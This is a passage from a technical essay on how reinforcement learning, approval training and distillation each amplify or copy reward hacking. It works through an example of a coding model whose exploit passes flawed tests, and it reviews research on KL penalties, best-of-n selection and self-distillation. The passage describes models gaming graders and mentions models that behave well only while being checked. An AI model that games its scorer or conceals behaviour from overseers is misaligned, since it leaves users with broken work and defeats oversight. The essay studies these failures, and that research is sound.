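Both updates are built from ∇ ln q(x), the direction to move the network's parameters to make x more likely. They differ in whether the teacher or the model itself generates x, and in how much weight each x gets. Approval training and outcome training differ only in the reward r.

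At the start of the example the average score is about 0.2, so a failure gets a weight of −0.2, an honest solution +0.8 and an exploit +1.3. The exploit has the largest weight but appears only once in 10,000 attempts, so the total push toward honest solutions is about 1,200 times the push toward the exploit, and early training appears to be working. Once nearly all the outputs are honest, the average score is close to 1, so honest solutions get a weight near zero while the exploit still gets +0.5. Without some limit, the average score keeps rising until the model gives only the exploit.

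Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse". A perfect scorer wouldn't prevent it, because the model would still give only the single best output.

The two updates differ less if someone selects which outputs to copy. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* (2026) describes a training loop that makes many slightly altered copies of a model, keeps the best performers, and trains one model on their outputs. *Iterative RandOpt* notes that the last step is a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for outputs from the selected copies and 0 for the rest.

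### Adding a KL penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J(q) = E over x from q of [r(x)] − β KL(q‖p)

A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small β lets the score dominate. The best possible q has a simple form:

q\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the score, which gives r(x) = β ln(q\*(x)/p(x)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

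J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals q\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of actions.

In the example, setting β = 0.1 multiplies the honest solution's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the exploit's by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. After rescaling, 93.1% of outputs are honest and 6.9% are exploits. At β = 0.05, the exploit's share is 92%. The odds of the exploit against the honest solution are e^(0.5/β)/2,000, so they rise very quickly as β falls, and the exploit is more common than the honest solution when β is below about 0.066.

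Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with p as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, RL with a KL penalty fits a model to a target distribution, as supervised training does. They conclude that RL may be the wrong framework, because it degenerates without this fitting and the target can be fitted well without RL.

But q\* is only the model's own output reweighted by a score, like the improved policy in Ghosh and colleagues' proof, so a flaw in the score makes the target flawed too.

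Real runs often stop long before they reach q\*. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties usually make little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. They lead to higher measured reward but no more true reward. The length of a run can therefore matter as much as its β in practice.

### An overseer that compares candidates

The imitation result changes if the overseer searches. Suppose it draws n programs from the model, scores them all and submits the best one. Write F(x) for the chance that a random output scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) for the chance that it scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the overseer then submits x with probability

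F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

With n = 16, the exploit is selected whenever it is among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or 0.16%. All 16 candidates fail 2.8% of the time, and the other 97.0% of submissions are honest. A model that imitates this overseer exactly will produce the same mixture.

In the next round the overseer draws 16 candidates from the improved model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that repeating best-of-n selection M times is the same as selecting once from nᴹ candidates. Two rounds of 16 are therefore equivalent to best-of-256, and four rounds to best-of-65,536, although the overseer never compares more than 16 programs at once. After four rounds of exact imitation, 99.9% of the outputs are exploits.

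| Training | Honest | Exploit | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating an overseer that doesn't search | 20% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Distilling best-of-16, one round | 97.0% | 0.16% | 1.44 |
| Two rounds | 97.5% | 2.5% | 1.68 |
| Three rounds | 66.4% | 33.6% | 3.53 |
| Four rounds | 0.1% | 99.9% | 9.19 |
| RL with β = 0.1 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 1.88 |
| RL with β = 0.05 | 8.3% | 91.7% | 8.29 |

The last column uses the exact KL divergence. Many papers instead use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which Beirami and colleagues prove is only an upper bound. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 10.09 for n = 65,536. It is accurate when n is too small for the same output to appear repeatedly, but it can be far too high when n is large enough that the top-scoring output is almost certain to appear. In the example, the divergence cannot exceed ln 10,000, or 9.21, which is its value when every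 output is the exploit.

Repeated distillation of an overseer that searches can therefore be as strong as a strong RL run. RL with β = 0.1 matches the exploit rate of best-of-716, which lies between two and three rounds of distillation. RL with β = 0.05 matches that of about best-of-25,000, which lies between three and four rounds.

The match is exact for a slightly different overseer. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a curator who picks one output from a large pool, with probabilities proportional to exp(r(x)). A new model then learns to imitate the picks. In the limit of a large pool, t rounds of this give the optimum of KL-penalized RL with β = 1/t. Ten rounds therefore produce the same 6.9% of exploits as RL with β = 0.1, and twenty rounds produce the same 92% as RL with β = 0.05.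 If the loop continues forever, the model converges to producing only the highest-scoring outputs.

Saunders needed unlimited computation to make his two updates agree, but this match holds after any number of rounds, as long as each imitation is perfect. The reward affects training only through the curator's choices and never enters the loss, so inspecting the loss function wouldn't reveal the optimization.

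Ferbach and colleagues also show that mixing original data into every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original distribution, but this protection can be weak. In the example, if half of each round's data came from the original distribution, the exploit's share would still settle at about 23%.

The case for imitation therefore depends on the ban on search that Hubinger and Saunders discussed. If the overseer submits the first program it writes, imitating it doesn't make the exploit more common, no matter how many rounds are run. If it submits the best of 16 programs, the exploit becomes about 16 times as common in each round while it is still rare.

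### On-policy distillation

Ordinary imitation has the practical weakness that the student learns only from situations the teacher gets into. A student that makes an early mistake ends up in a situation that never came up in training, and its errors compound. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write and the teacher grade each token (a word or piece of a word). Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) sets out the algorithm in four steps:

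1. The student writes an answer, and the program records the probability that the student gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the same answer, and the program records the probability that the teacher would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets a reward equal to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. An ordinary RL update makes the tokens with positive rewards more likely and the others less likely.

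If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is ln 0.05 − ln 0.5, or −2.3. When the two always assign the same probabilities, every reward is zero and training no longer changes the student.

In RL code that already has a KL penalty, this can be a one-line change that makes the teacher, instead of the starting model, the reference for the penalty. LMSYS (2026), a group that builds open-source tools for language models, describes Miles, a training library in which setting the task reward to zero gives pure distillation. With a nonzero task reward, Miles trains on both the reward and the distillation signal.

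The mathematics is equally close. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation is KL-penalized RL with the reward

r(x) = ln(T(x)/p(x))

and β = 1. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives q\*(x) = p(x) · T(x)/p(x) = T(x), so the best the student can do is to match the teacher. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) derives the same equivalence token by token and emphasizes that it is exact.

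The updates can now be compared term by term. Each one averages ∇ ln q(x) over some set of outputs, and they differ only as follows:

| Training | Who writes x | Weight on ∇ ln q(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Teacher | 1 |
| Approval | Model | Overseer's rating − b |
| Outcome | Model | Measured result − b |
| Either of these with a KL penalty | Model | Score − b − β ln(q(x)/p(x)) |
| On-policy distillation | Model | ln T(x) − ln q(x) |

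*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) considers a teacher that is the optimum of KL-penalized RL from the student's starting point. The first distillation update then has exactly the same direction as the first RL update and differs only in size. So when an overseer delegates to RL and then distills the specialist R into A⁺ in this way, the first update moves A⁺ in the same direction as RL would have.

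Thinking Machines, an AI company, calls the distillation objective "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the student's behavior is likely under the teacher. The objective is unhackable only relative to the teacher. If the teacher is the specialist from the β = 0.05 run, a student that matches it perfectly has zero loss and still gives the exploit 92% of the time.

Even the narrower claim depends on keeping the reward and the penalty in balance. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor λ, which changes the optimum to

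q(x) ∝ T(x)^λ · p(x)^(1−λ)

With λ above 1, the student moves past the teacher, continuing in the direction from the starting model to the teacher. Yang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter starting model that averaged 15.4% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, and a teacher produced by training that model with RL, which averaged 46.0%. Ordinary distillation brought the student to 46.5%, and λ = 1.25 brought it to 48.0%. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and performance could drop. They suggest that the student was then exploiting the reward by favoring tokens whose ratio T/p happened to be excessively large.

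In the three-output example, a student of the best-of-16 overseer with λ = 1.25 would fail less often (0.8% instead of 2.8%) but exploit more often (0.22% instead of 0.16%). Going beyond the teacher exaggerates every difference between the teacher and the starting model, including the teacher's faults.

### How the scorer ranks the exploit

RL favors the exploit in the example because it scores half a point more than an honest solution. If the scorer gave the exploit 0, RL would produce it about once in 44 million outputs with β = 0.1 and about once in a trillion with β = 0.05. Stronger optimization would then make the model safer. The quality of the scorer therefore matters as much as the strength of the optimization, and a KL divergence of 8 nats is hard to interpret without knowing what the score rewards.

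A plain pass-or-fail test suite is an intermediate case, because it gives the exploit and the honest solution the same score of 1. The formula for q\* then multiplies both by the same factor, so the odds of the exploit against the honest solution stay at 1 to 2,000. However small β is, the exploit's share never exceeds 0.05%. An exploit can dominate only if it scores higher than the honest solutions, which might happen if the score includes a bonus for speed or if the problem is so hard that honest attempts often fail a test.

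The size of the error matters for RL but not for best-of-n selection, which uses only the ranking. If the exploit scored 3 instead of 1.5, RL with β = 0.1 would produce it nearly every time, while one round of best-of-16 would still produce it 0.16% of the time. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes their method more robust to reward hacking. However, it protects only against large errors. If the exploit scored 1.001, RL with β = 0.05 would produce it about 0.05% of the time, but four rounds of best-of-16 would still produce it 99.9% of the time.

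A scorer can also be good at the start of training and bad later. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) extends Ferbach and colleagues' analysis to curators whose scores differ from what users want. A round of retraining improves the true result as long as the curator's scores and users' preferences are positively correlated across the model's current outputs. In the example, they start out positively correlated because high scores mostly separate honest solutions from failures. With the curator who picks in proportion to exp(r), honest solutions reach 98.0% after six rounds. Few failures are left by then, so the scorer mainly separates honest solutions from exploits, and it ranks the exploits higher. From the seventh round on, each round makes the model worse, even though the scorer hasn't changed and the average score is still rising.

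The obvious remedy is to improve the scorer along with the model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this, using a "gold-standard" reward model to stand in for the truth. Overoptimization shrank over successive rounds as the learned reward models got closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and the problem never disappeared. Approval-based distillation partly builds in this remedy, since a new overseer does the rating in each round. A test suite written for a delegated run keeps its flaws unless the overseer revises it.

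### What three outputs leave out

The example treats a model as a list of three probabilities for one problem. A real network uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one changes its behavior on others. A model that learns to look up test outputs where the tests are weak may do the same where they are strong, or learn something broader about satisfying graders. A student trained to imitate 1,000 of its teacher's programs must also generalize to write the next one, and the formulas don't predict how either model will generalize.

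The formulas also assume that training finds every output with nonzero probability. If a run makes 32 attempts at each problem, an exploit with a probability of 0.0001 per attempt has only a 0.3% chance of appearing on any one problem. If it doesn't appear, the scorer's error has no effect on that update. Over 10,000 such problems, it would appear about 32 times. The optimization strength calculated from the formulas can therefore overstate the danger of a short run and still be a fair guide to a long one.

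Exploration can also make the danger worse. In the formulas, an output with zero probability under p stays at zero. Real training can make an output common even if it was once so rare that nobody would have sampled it, because each update changes which outputs the model samples next. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared distilled best-of-N selection with on-policy RL on an assistant trained to keep its users coming back. Distillation matched RL on the predicted outcome at a fraction of the cost. The distilled model could only reweight behaviors that the base model already showed, whereas RL had no such limit. The paper warns that a reward "safe to select against is not always safe to optimize against".

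Distillation in that experiment was also far from exact. Direct imitation of the selected outputs did worse than the selection itself. Even the better methods, which transferred the teacher's gain in predicted retention, did not reproduce all of the teacher's behavior. The table rows that assume perfect copying are therefore idealized, as are those that assume RL reaches its optimum.

Finally, the formulas don't specify what forms inside the network. An honest model and one that behaves well only while being checked can have the same output probabilities on every training problem, in which case each of these objectives gives both models the same value.

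### How much each attempt teaches

The weights in the table also differ in how much information they carry. Imitation training can supply the teacher's whole probability distribution for every token, or at least the token the teacher chose, whereas outcome training supplies one number for the entire attempt. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that all the tokens share this number and that it doesn't identify how useful any single decision was.

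Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) quantifies the comparison. In a policy-gradient update, the reward function affects only the weight r(x) − b, because ∇ ln q(x) depends only on the model and the output. An update therefore can't carry more information about the reward function than that weight does. For a pass-or-fail result, this is at most 1 bit. It would be 0.72 bits at the example's 20% success rate, and it is zero if every attempt fails. Text typically carries about 1 bit per token, so a demonstration of 1,000 tokens has about 1,000 bits. That figure is the information needed to memorize the text, and it overstates how much helps with new problems.

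By this count, a model trained on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each learns at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with 5.3 million attempts, learned at most 5.3 million bits. If a model learns so little from RL, a very small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the network and trains small added matrices. Even with only 3 million added parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model, the smallest number tested, RL with LoRA worked as well as RL on the entire network. The limit applies to policy gradients, not to RL in general. An agent that also learns to predict its surroundings could learn much more from each attempt.

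The difference shows up in training speed. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics by RL for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the starting model. With on-policy distillation, the copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps. That count excludes the RL training that had already found the solutions. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that RL on test results alone needs far more steps than distillation to reach comparable accuracy.

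One graded answer illustrates this extra detail. A student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and failed to account for the ice melting. The teacher's grades penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the earlier tokens. A test of only the final answer would have penalized every token equally, including the sensible ones.

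Beren Millidge argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that counting bits is misleading. RL can make a model much better at a task within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. He thinks this is because the few bits RL provides are all about succeeding at the task, while most of the bits in a text concern incidental details, such as which of two synonyms comes next. He sets aside cases where the reward is wrong. His argument implies that RL is risky in those cases, because the training signal will also be concentrated on the reward's errors.

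In one sense, sparse signals leave more of the solution unspecified by the overseer. A pass mark carries no information about the hidden calendar upload, whereas a demonstration without one penalizes it token by token. Thinking Machines found a milder version of this effect when it trained on a single mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 256 attempts per step. On-policy distillation roughly reproduced the teacher's general ability, whereas RL that repeats one problem often only teaches the model to memorize the answer.

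But with a sparse reward, the starting model determines whatever the scorer doesn't check. Under the formula for q\*, two outputs with equal scores keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. If 1 in 10,000 passing programs uploaded calendars before the RL run, 1 in 10,000 still does at the optimum. Imitation would instead bring the rate to the overseer's own, which might be zero. For a delegated run, it therefore matters a great deal whether R starts from a model that earlier rounds of distillation have brought close to the overseer. The guarantee that relative odds are preserved also weakens as a run moves away from the idealized optimum, because updates that reward one habit can change others that the score ignores.

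Approval training also provides sparse feedback when the overseer rates a whole program with a single number. Even if the overseer spent an hour reading the code, the model receives only that number. By the information argument, approval training therefore belongs with outcome training rather than with imitation. An overseer could narrow the gap with imitation by rating each line or step, but this would take more work.

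## Experiments on what each kind of training teaches

The formulas don't predict what a real network will learn. If outcome training finds solutions that distillation would not, or changes a model more, a delegated run should be riskier than distillation even with a decent scorer. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on mathematics and programming problems, and many of the results suggest the opposite.

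### The toy problems of 2018

Christiano and colleagues ran the most direct test of iterated amplification, applying the loop to permutations and four other toy problems. In one of those four, the model is given 64 points joined by one-way links and must find the distance from one point to another. The stand-in for H asks which point comes first on the way, asks how far that point is from the destination, and adds one. Training started with 8 points and moved to larger problems whenever the model predicted at least 85% of the amplified system's answers correctly.

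Throughout training, the model was less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. It still improved, because each gain in accuracy made its copies better at helping that system answer slightly harder questions.

These experiments can't show whether delegation differs from distillation, because they compared iterated amplification only with supervised learning from the correct answers, not with RL on the same problems. Adding RL might not have shown much anyway, because nearly every question had one right answer. Any two methods that mastered a problem would give the same outputs, and a program could check them without error. The model also started from random weights, whereas a delegated run would normally start from a language model with many abilities and habits. Christiano and colleagues listed supervised distillation among their simplifications. They suspected that many important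 applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training the model to maximize it.

### Copying a larger model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, compared the two kinds of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes outcome training on a 671-billion-parameter model, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then built its R1 model through a longer process that also used example answers and learned rewards for helpfulness and safety.

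DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps. It also fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size, without any RL, on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
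|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, trained by RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model did better on every test and came within about seven points of its teacher on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the cheaper way to improve a small model, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL. The starting model also mattered, since RL produced no meaningful improvement on AIME in DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters.

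### Many attempts at the same problem

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. To tell these apart, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then

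pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves each problem in a set on 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training makes it solve half of the problems every time and the other half never, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models were ahead when k was small, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

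With hundreds of attempts, a model might get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model could solve on one benchmark. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. They also checked how likely the base model was to produce the RL-trained model's solutions, and found them about as likely as the base model's own more probable outputs. That check covered only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

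A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while current RL mostly makes it better at finding the ones it already had.

If they are right, then a delegated run will mostly find exploits that R's starting model could already produce. An overseer who samples from that model beforehand could still miss them. An exploit with a probability of one in 10,000, like the one in the scheduling example, would appear in a set of 256 samples only 2.5% of the time, but it will appear many times in a run of millions of attempts.

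### Whether the limit holds

ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged RL, reached a different conclusion. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL argues that long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate pass@256 is practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often and can make it worse at other problems. Most of the updates came from such problems.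 Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

An overall fall in pass@256 can therefore hide gains. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a fair number became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes among the eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Because every attempt at such a problem failed, an update can only make those answers less likely, which raises the probability of others.

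They go a little too far in treating any problem with one observed success as solved. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts has about a 0.8% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 23%. Training on that success could still make the model much better at the problem. That would be another way for RL to extend what a model can do, so it hardly supports the case for a limit.

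Other work from 2026 also treats the limit as conditional. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of its ability, then uses RL to consolidate what it has learned, so the gains can't be attributed to RL alone. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that RL leaves a model's internal representations largely unchanged and improves performance most on easy problems. Learning on hard problems can extend the range of problems the model can solve, but the model forgets how to solve some easy ones in the process.

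Studies of the networks' internals also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) attributes the improvement to changes in the output distribution, not in how the model represents its arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that rise from near zero early in RL training to clearly positive by the end. Both findings could be true, since the first concerns one kind of representation and the second concerns a few features among many that were there from the start.

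Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives every text some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it would produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. If RL raises a solution's probability from one in 100,000 to one in ten, a theorist could argue that the starting model was already able to produce it, but an overseer that had sampled that model 256 times would almost certainly not have seen it.

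The limit is also not a general law of RL, since AlphaZero started from random play and ended up beating the strongest conventional chess engine. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that the severity of the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. Yue and Chen and their colleagues trained or tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek got little from RL on its smallest models and a great deal on its largest, so a long run on a frontier model in 2026 may do more than sharpen abilities the model already has.

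### How far each method moves a model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that RL changed models less than imitation did. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and copies of a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and others by RL with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. At the same score on the new task, the RL-trained models had moved less in KL divergence and had kept much more of their other abilities.

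A toy experiment shows why RL can change a network less than supervised training does. A small network is given a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. RL rewards all five, so the network can keep whichever even answers it was already most likely to give. Supervised labels are one arbitrary choice among the correct answers, so the network has to change its answers to match. In this experiment, KL divergence from the starting model accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot, compared with 71% in the language models.

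Shenfeld and colleagues then tested which feature of RL was responsible. Training the model on its own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, changed the model about as little as full RL did. A method that penalized wrong answers but used outputs from another source behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. The deciding factor was therefore whether the model learned from its own outputs. In the toy problem, supervised training beat RL when the labels were the correct answers closest to the network's existing behavior.

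They also proved, under some simplifying conditions, that RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the model closest to the starting model that always passes. In the scheduling example, the starting model passes 20.01% of the time if the tests accept both honest solutions and exploits. The closest model that always passes is ln(1/0.2001), or 1.61 nats, away from it. If the overseer always writes in a compact style that the starting model uses in only 1% of its programs, a perfect imitator of the overseer is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, away, although its programs may be no better.

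A later study, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), disputes how much of this is due to a model learning from its own outputs. It points out that comparisons between RL and fine-tuning usually change several things at once. Its experiments distilled strong models into weaker ones and separately varied which model wrote the outputs, the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate (how large each update is). The learning rate determined how much the models forgot, and which model wrote the outputs often made little difference. This weakens the explanation in *RL's Razor* more than the result, since Shenfeld and colleagues had compared dozens of training settings for each method. The later study also compared only forms of distillation, so it doesn't show how RL would have done.

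The direction of the KL divergence used in distillation affects what the student learns. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, gave teachers extra facts, extra skill at combining facts, or both. On-policy distillation, in which the student generates text and the teacher scores each token, reliably passed on the skill but almost none of the facts. It did pass on the facts when they reversed the KL divergence, so that the loss penalized the student for giving low probability to the teacher's likely outputs. Ordinary imitation uses this second direction, and the distilled models that DeepSeek and Yue and colleagues tested were trained with it too. Their finding that distillation adds something new may therefore not hold for every kind of distillation.

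These results suggest that distillation isn't always gentler than RL, since imitating an unfamiliar teacher can move a model much further, as measured by KL divergence. But a large divergence may reflect only a harmless change of style, and a small average divergence can hide a serious fault. Suppose that 1% of the problems in a delegated run are so hard that the starting model writes an honest solution once in a million attempts and an exploit once in 10,000. On those problems, the closest model that always passes would give the exploit 99% of the time, yet they would add only 0.09 nats to the run's average divergence. RL's preference for solutions close to the starting model is therefore reassuring only where honest solutions are closer than exploits.

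### When the teacher is the same model with help

DeepSeek's small models learned from a much larger one, whereas the teacher in iterated amplification is built from copies of the student. Self-distillation, which spread quickly in 2026, is a closer analogy because its teacher is the student with some extra help.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use a copy of the model as the teacher, giving it an expert's answer and asking it to respond in its own way. The student gets only the question and learns from the teacher by on-policy distillation. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with an example. With the example, the model was 0.68 nats from the original, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the examples directly. In another experiment, one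 model learned three skills in succession by this method without losing the earlier ones. Under ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began.

The method is formally both RL and imitation. Its reward is how much more probable an answer becomes when the model has seen the expert's example. This is the reward from on-policy distillation, with the copy of the model that has seen the example as the teacher. No test or rater assigns a score, but the method still needs a source for the expert's example.

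*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback in place of an expert. When a program written by the model crashes, a copy of the model acts as the teacher and processes the attempt again with the error message included. The teacher gives lower probabilities to tokens that the error message suggests were mistakes, and the original model is trained on the difference between its probabilities and the teacher's. On LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 48.8%, against 41.2% with GRPO, a standard form of outcome training. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. When the only feedback was whether an answer was right, the teacher was given one of the model's successful attempts instead. Self-distillation still averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better in biology.

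In this method, the test results influence the student through what the teacher reads, not directly as a reward. A flawed test suite is still a danger, because the teacher's instructions present a passing attempt as a correct solution. If the passing program only recognizes the twelve test inputs, the teacher will be given that program as a model answer when it grades genuine attempts. Whether it would then favor the exploit depends on how well it reads code.

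*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) tested this method and a related one on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It found that the reported gains do not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and it attributes most of them to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had. The updates were also only weakly aligned with those that would directly increase the reward. This is discouraging for iterated amplification, which needs each student to absorb what its helped copies can do and then use it on new questions.

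The kind of help the teacher gets seems to matter. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, showing the teacher a complete solution can harm models that reason at length, while error messages and critiques about the specific mistake tend to help. A student can also learn shortcuts that depend on information it won't have later. An amplified system could cause the same problem if it looked something up and the student learned to state the result without looking it up.

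Most self-distillation also has an external check that amplification is supposed to work without. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) notes that earlier work gave the teacher either the correct answer or extra information that had been checked against it. Hᴬ has no correct answers to check against for the most important problems.

*LoOPSD* (2026) is closer to amplification because the teacher's only help can be more computation. The teacher is the current model with some of its layers repeated. A search finds which layers are useful to repeat, distillation trains the model without repeated layers to match the teacher, and the loop starts again from the improved model. The loop stops when no repetition improves validation performance, or after a set number of rounds.

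Search followed by distillation can also beat standard RL. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt*, which distills the best of many slightly altered copies of a model, reached 92.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model. Two standard RL algorithms scored lower with the same amount of computation. The loop still chose its teachers by their performance on the task, so the result is not evidence about a team that works without a score.

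### Teachers that RL had already trained

The comparisons by DeepSeek and by Yue and colleagues have a serious confound. R1 had learned by RL, so some of what its students gained was first found by RL in a larger model. DeepSeek effectively compared RL on a small model with RL on a large model followed by imitation, and the second worked better. This result is hardly evidence that imitation discovers more than RL.

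Experiments in which the teacher and student are the same size suggest that copying alone adds little. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the student performed about as well as its RL-trained teacher after ordinary distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the outputs of an RL-trained one, and it matched the RL-trained model's balance between learning and forgetting. The larger teacher therefore probably explains most of the 26-point gap on AIME between DeepSeek's two small models.

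*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that could help separate the two contributions. It compares the teacher's probabilities before and after RL and trains the student only on the change, so the student learns the effect of RL without imitating the rest of the teacher's behavior.

The base models may also have been influenced by RL, since recent training data can include text written by RL-trained models. DeepSeek therefore repeated its experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning models. After about 10,000 steps of RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version tuned to follow instructions. So RL can produce a large improvement even when the base model's training data contains no such text.

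R1 and its students resemble a delegated run followed by distillation. Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that, besides R's discoveries, A⁺ might pick up traits that don't show in the answers. To test whether distillation by itself teaches different things from RL, researchers would need to compare distillation from a teacher made only of people and copies of an untuned model with an RL run that starts from the same model and uses the same amount of computation. The 2018 experiments came closest to having such a teacher, but they didn't include an RL run.

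## Experiments and deployments in which trained models misbehave

Experiments partly support the view that outcome training creates bad behavior and distillation only copies it. If this were always true, an overseer could protect the loop by checking R before distilling from it. But distillation can also transfer traits nobody can see in the training data, and in one experiment it produced a fault the teacher almost never showed.

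### Traits that pass through unrelated data

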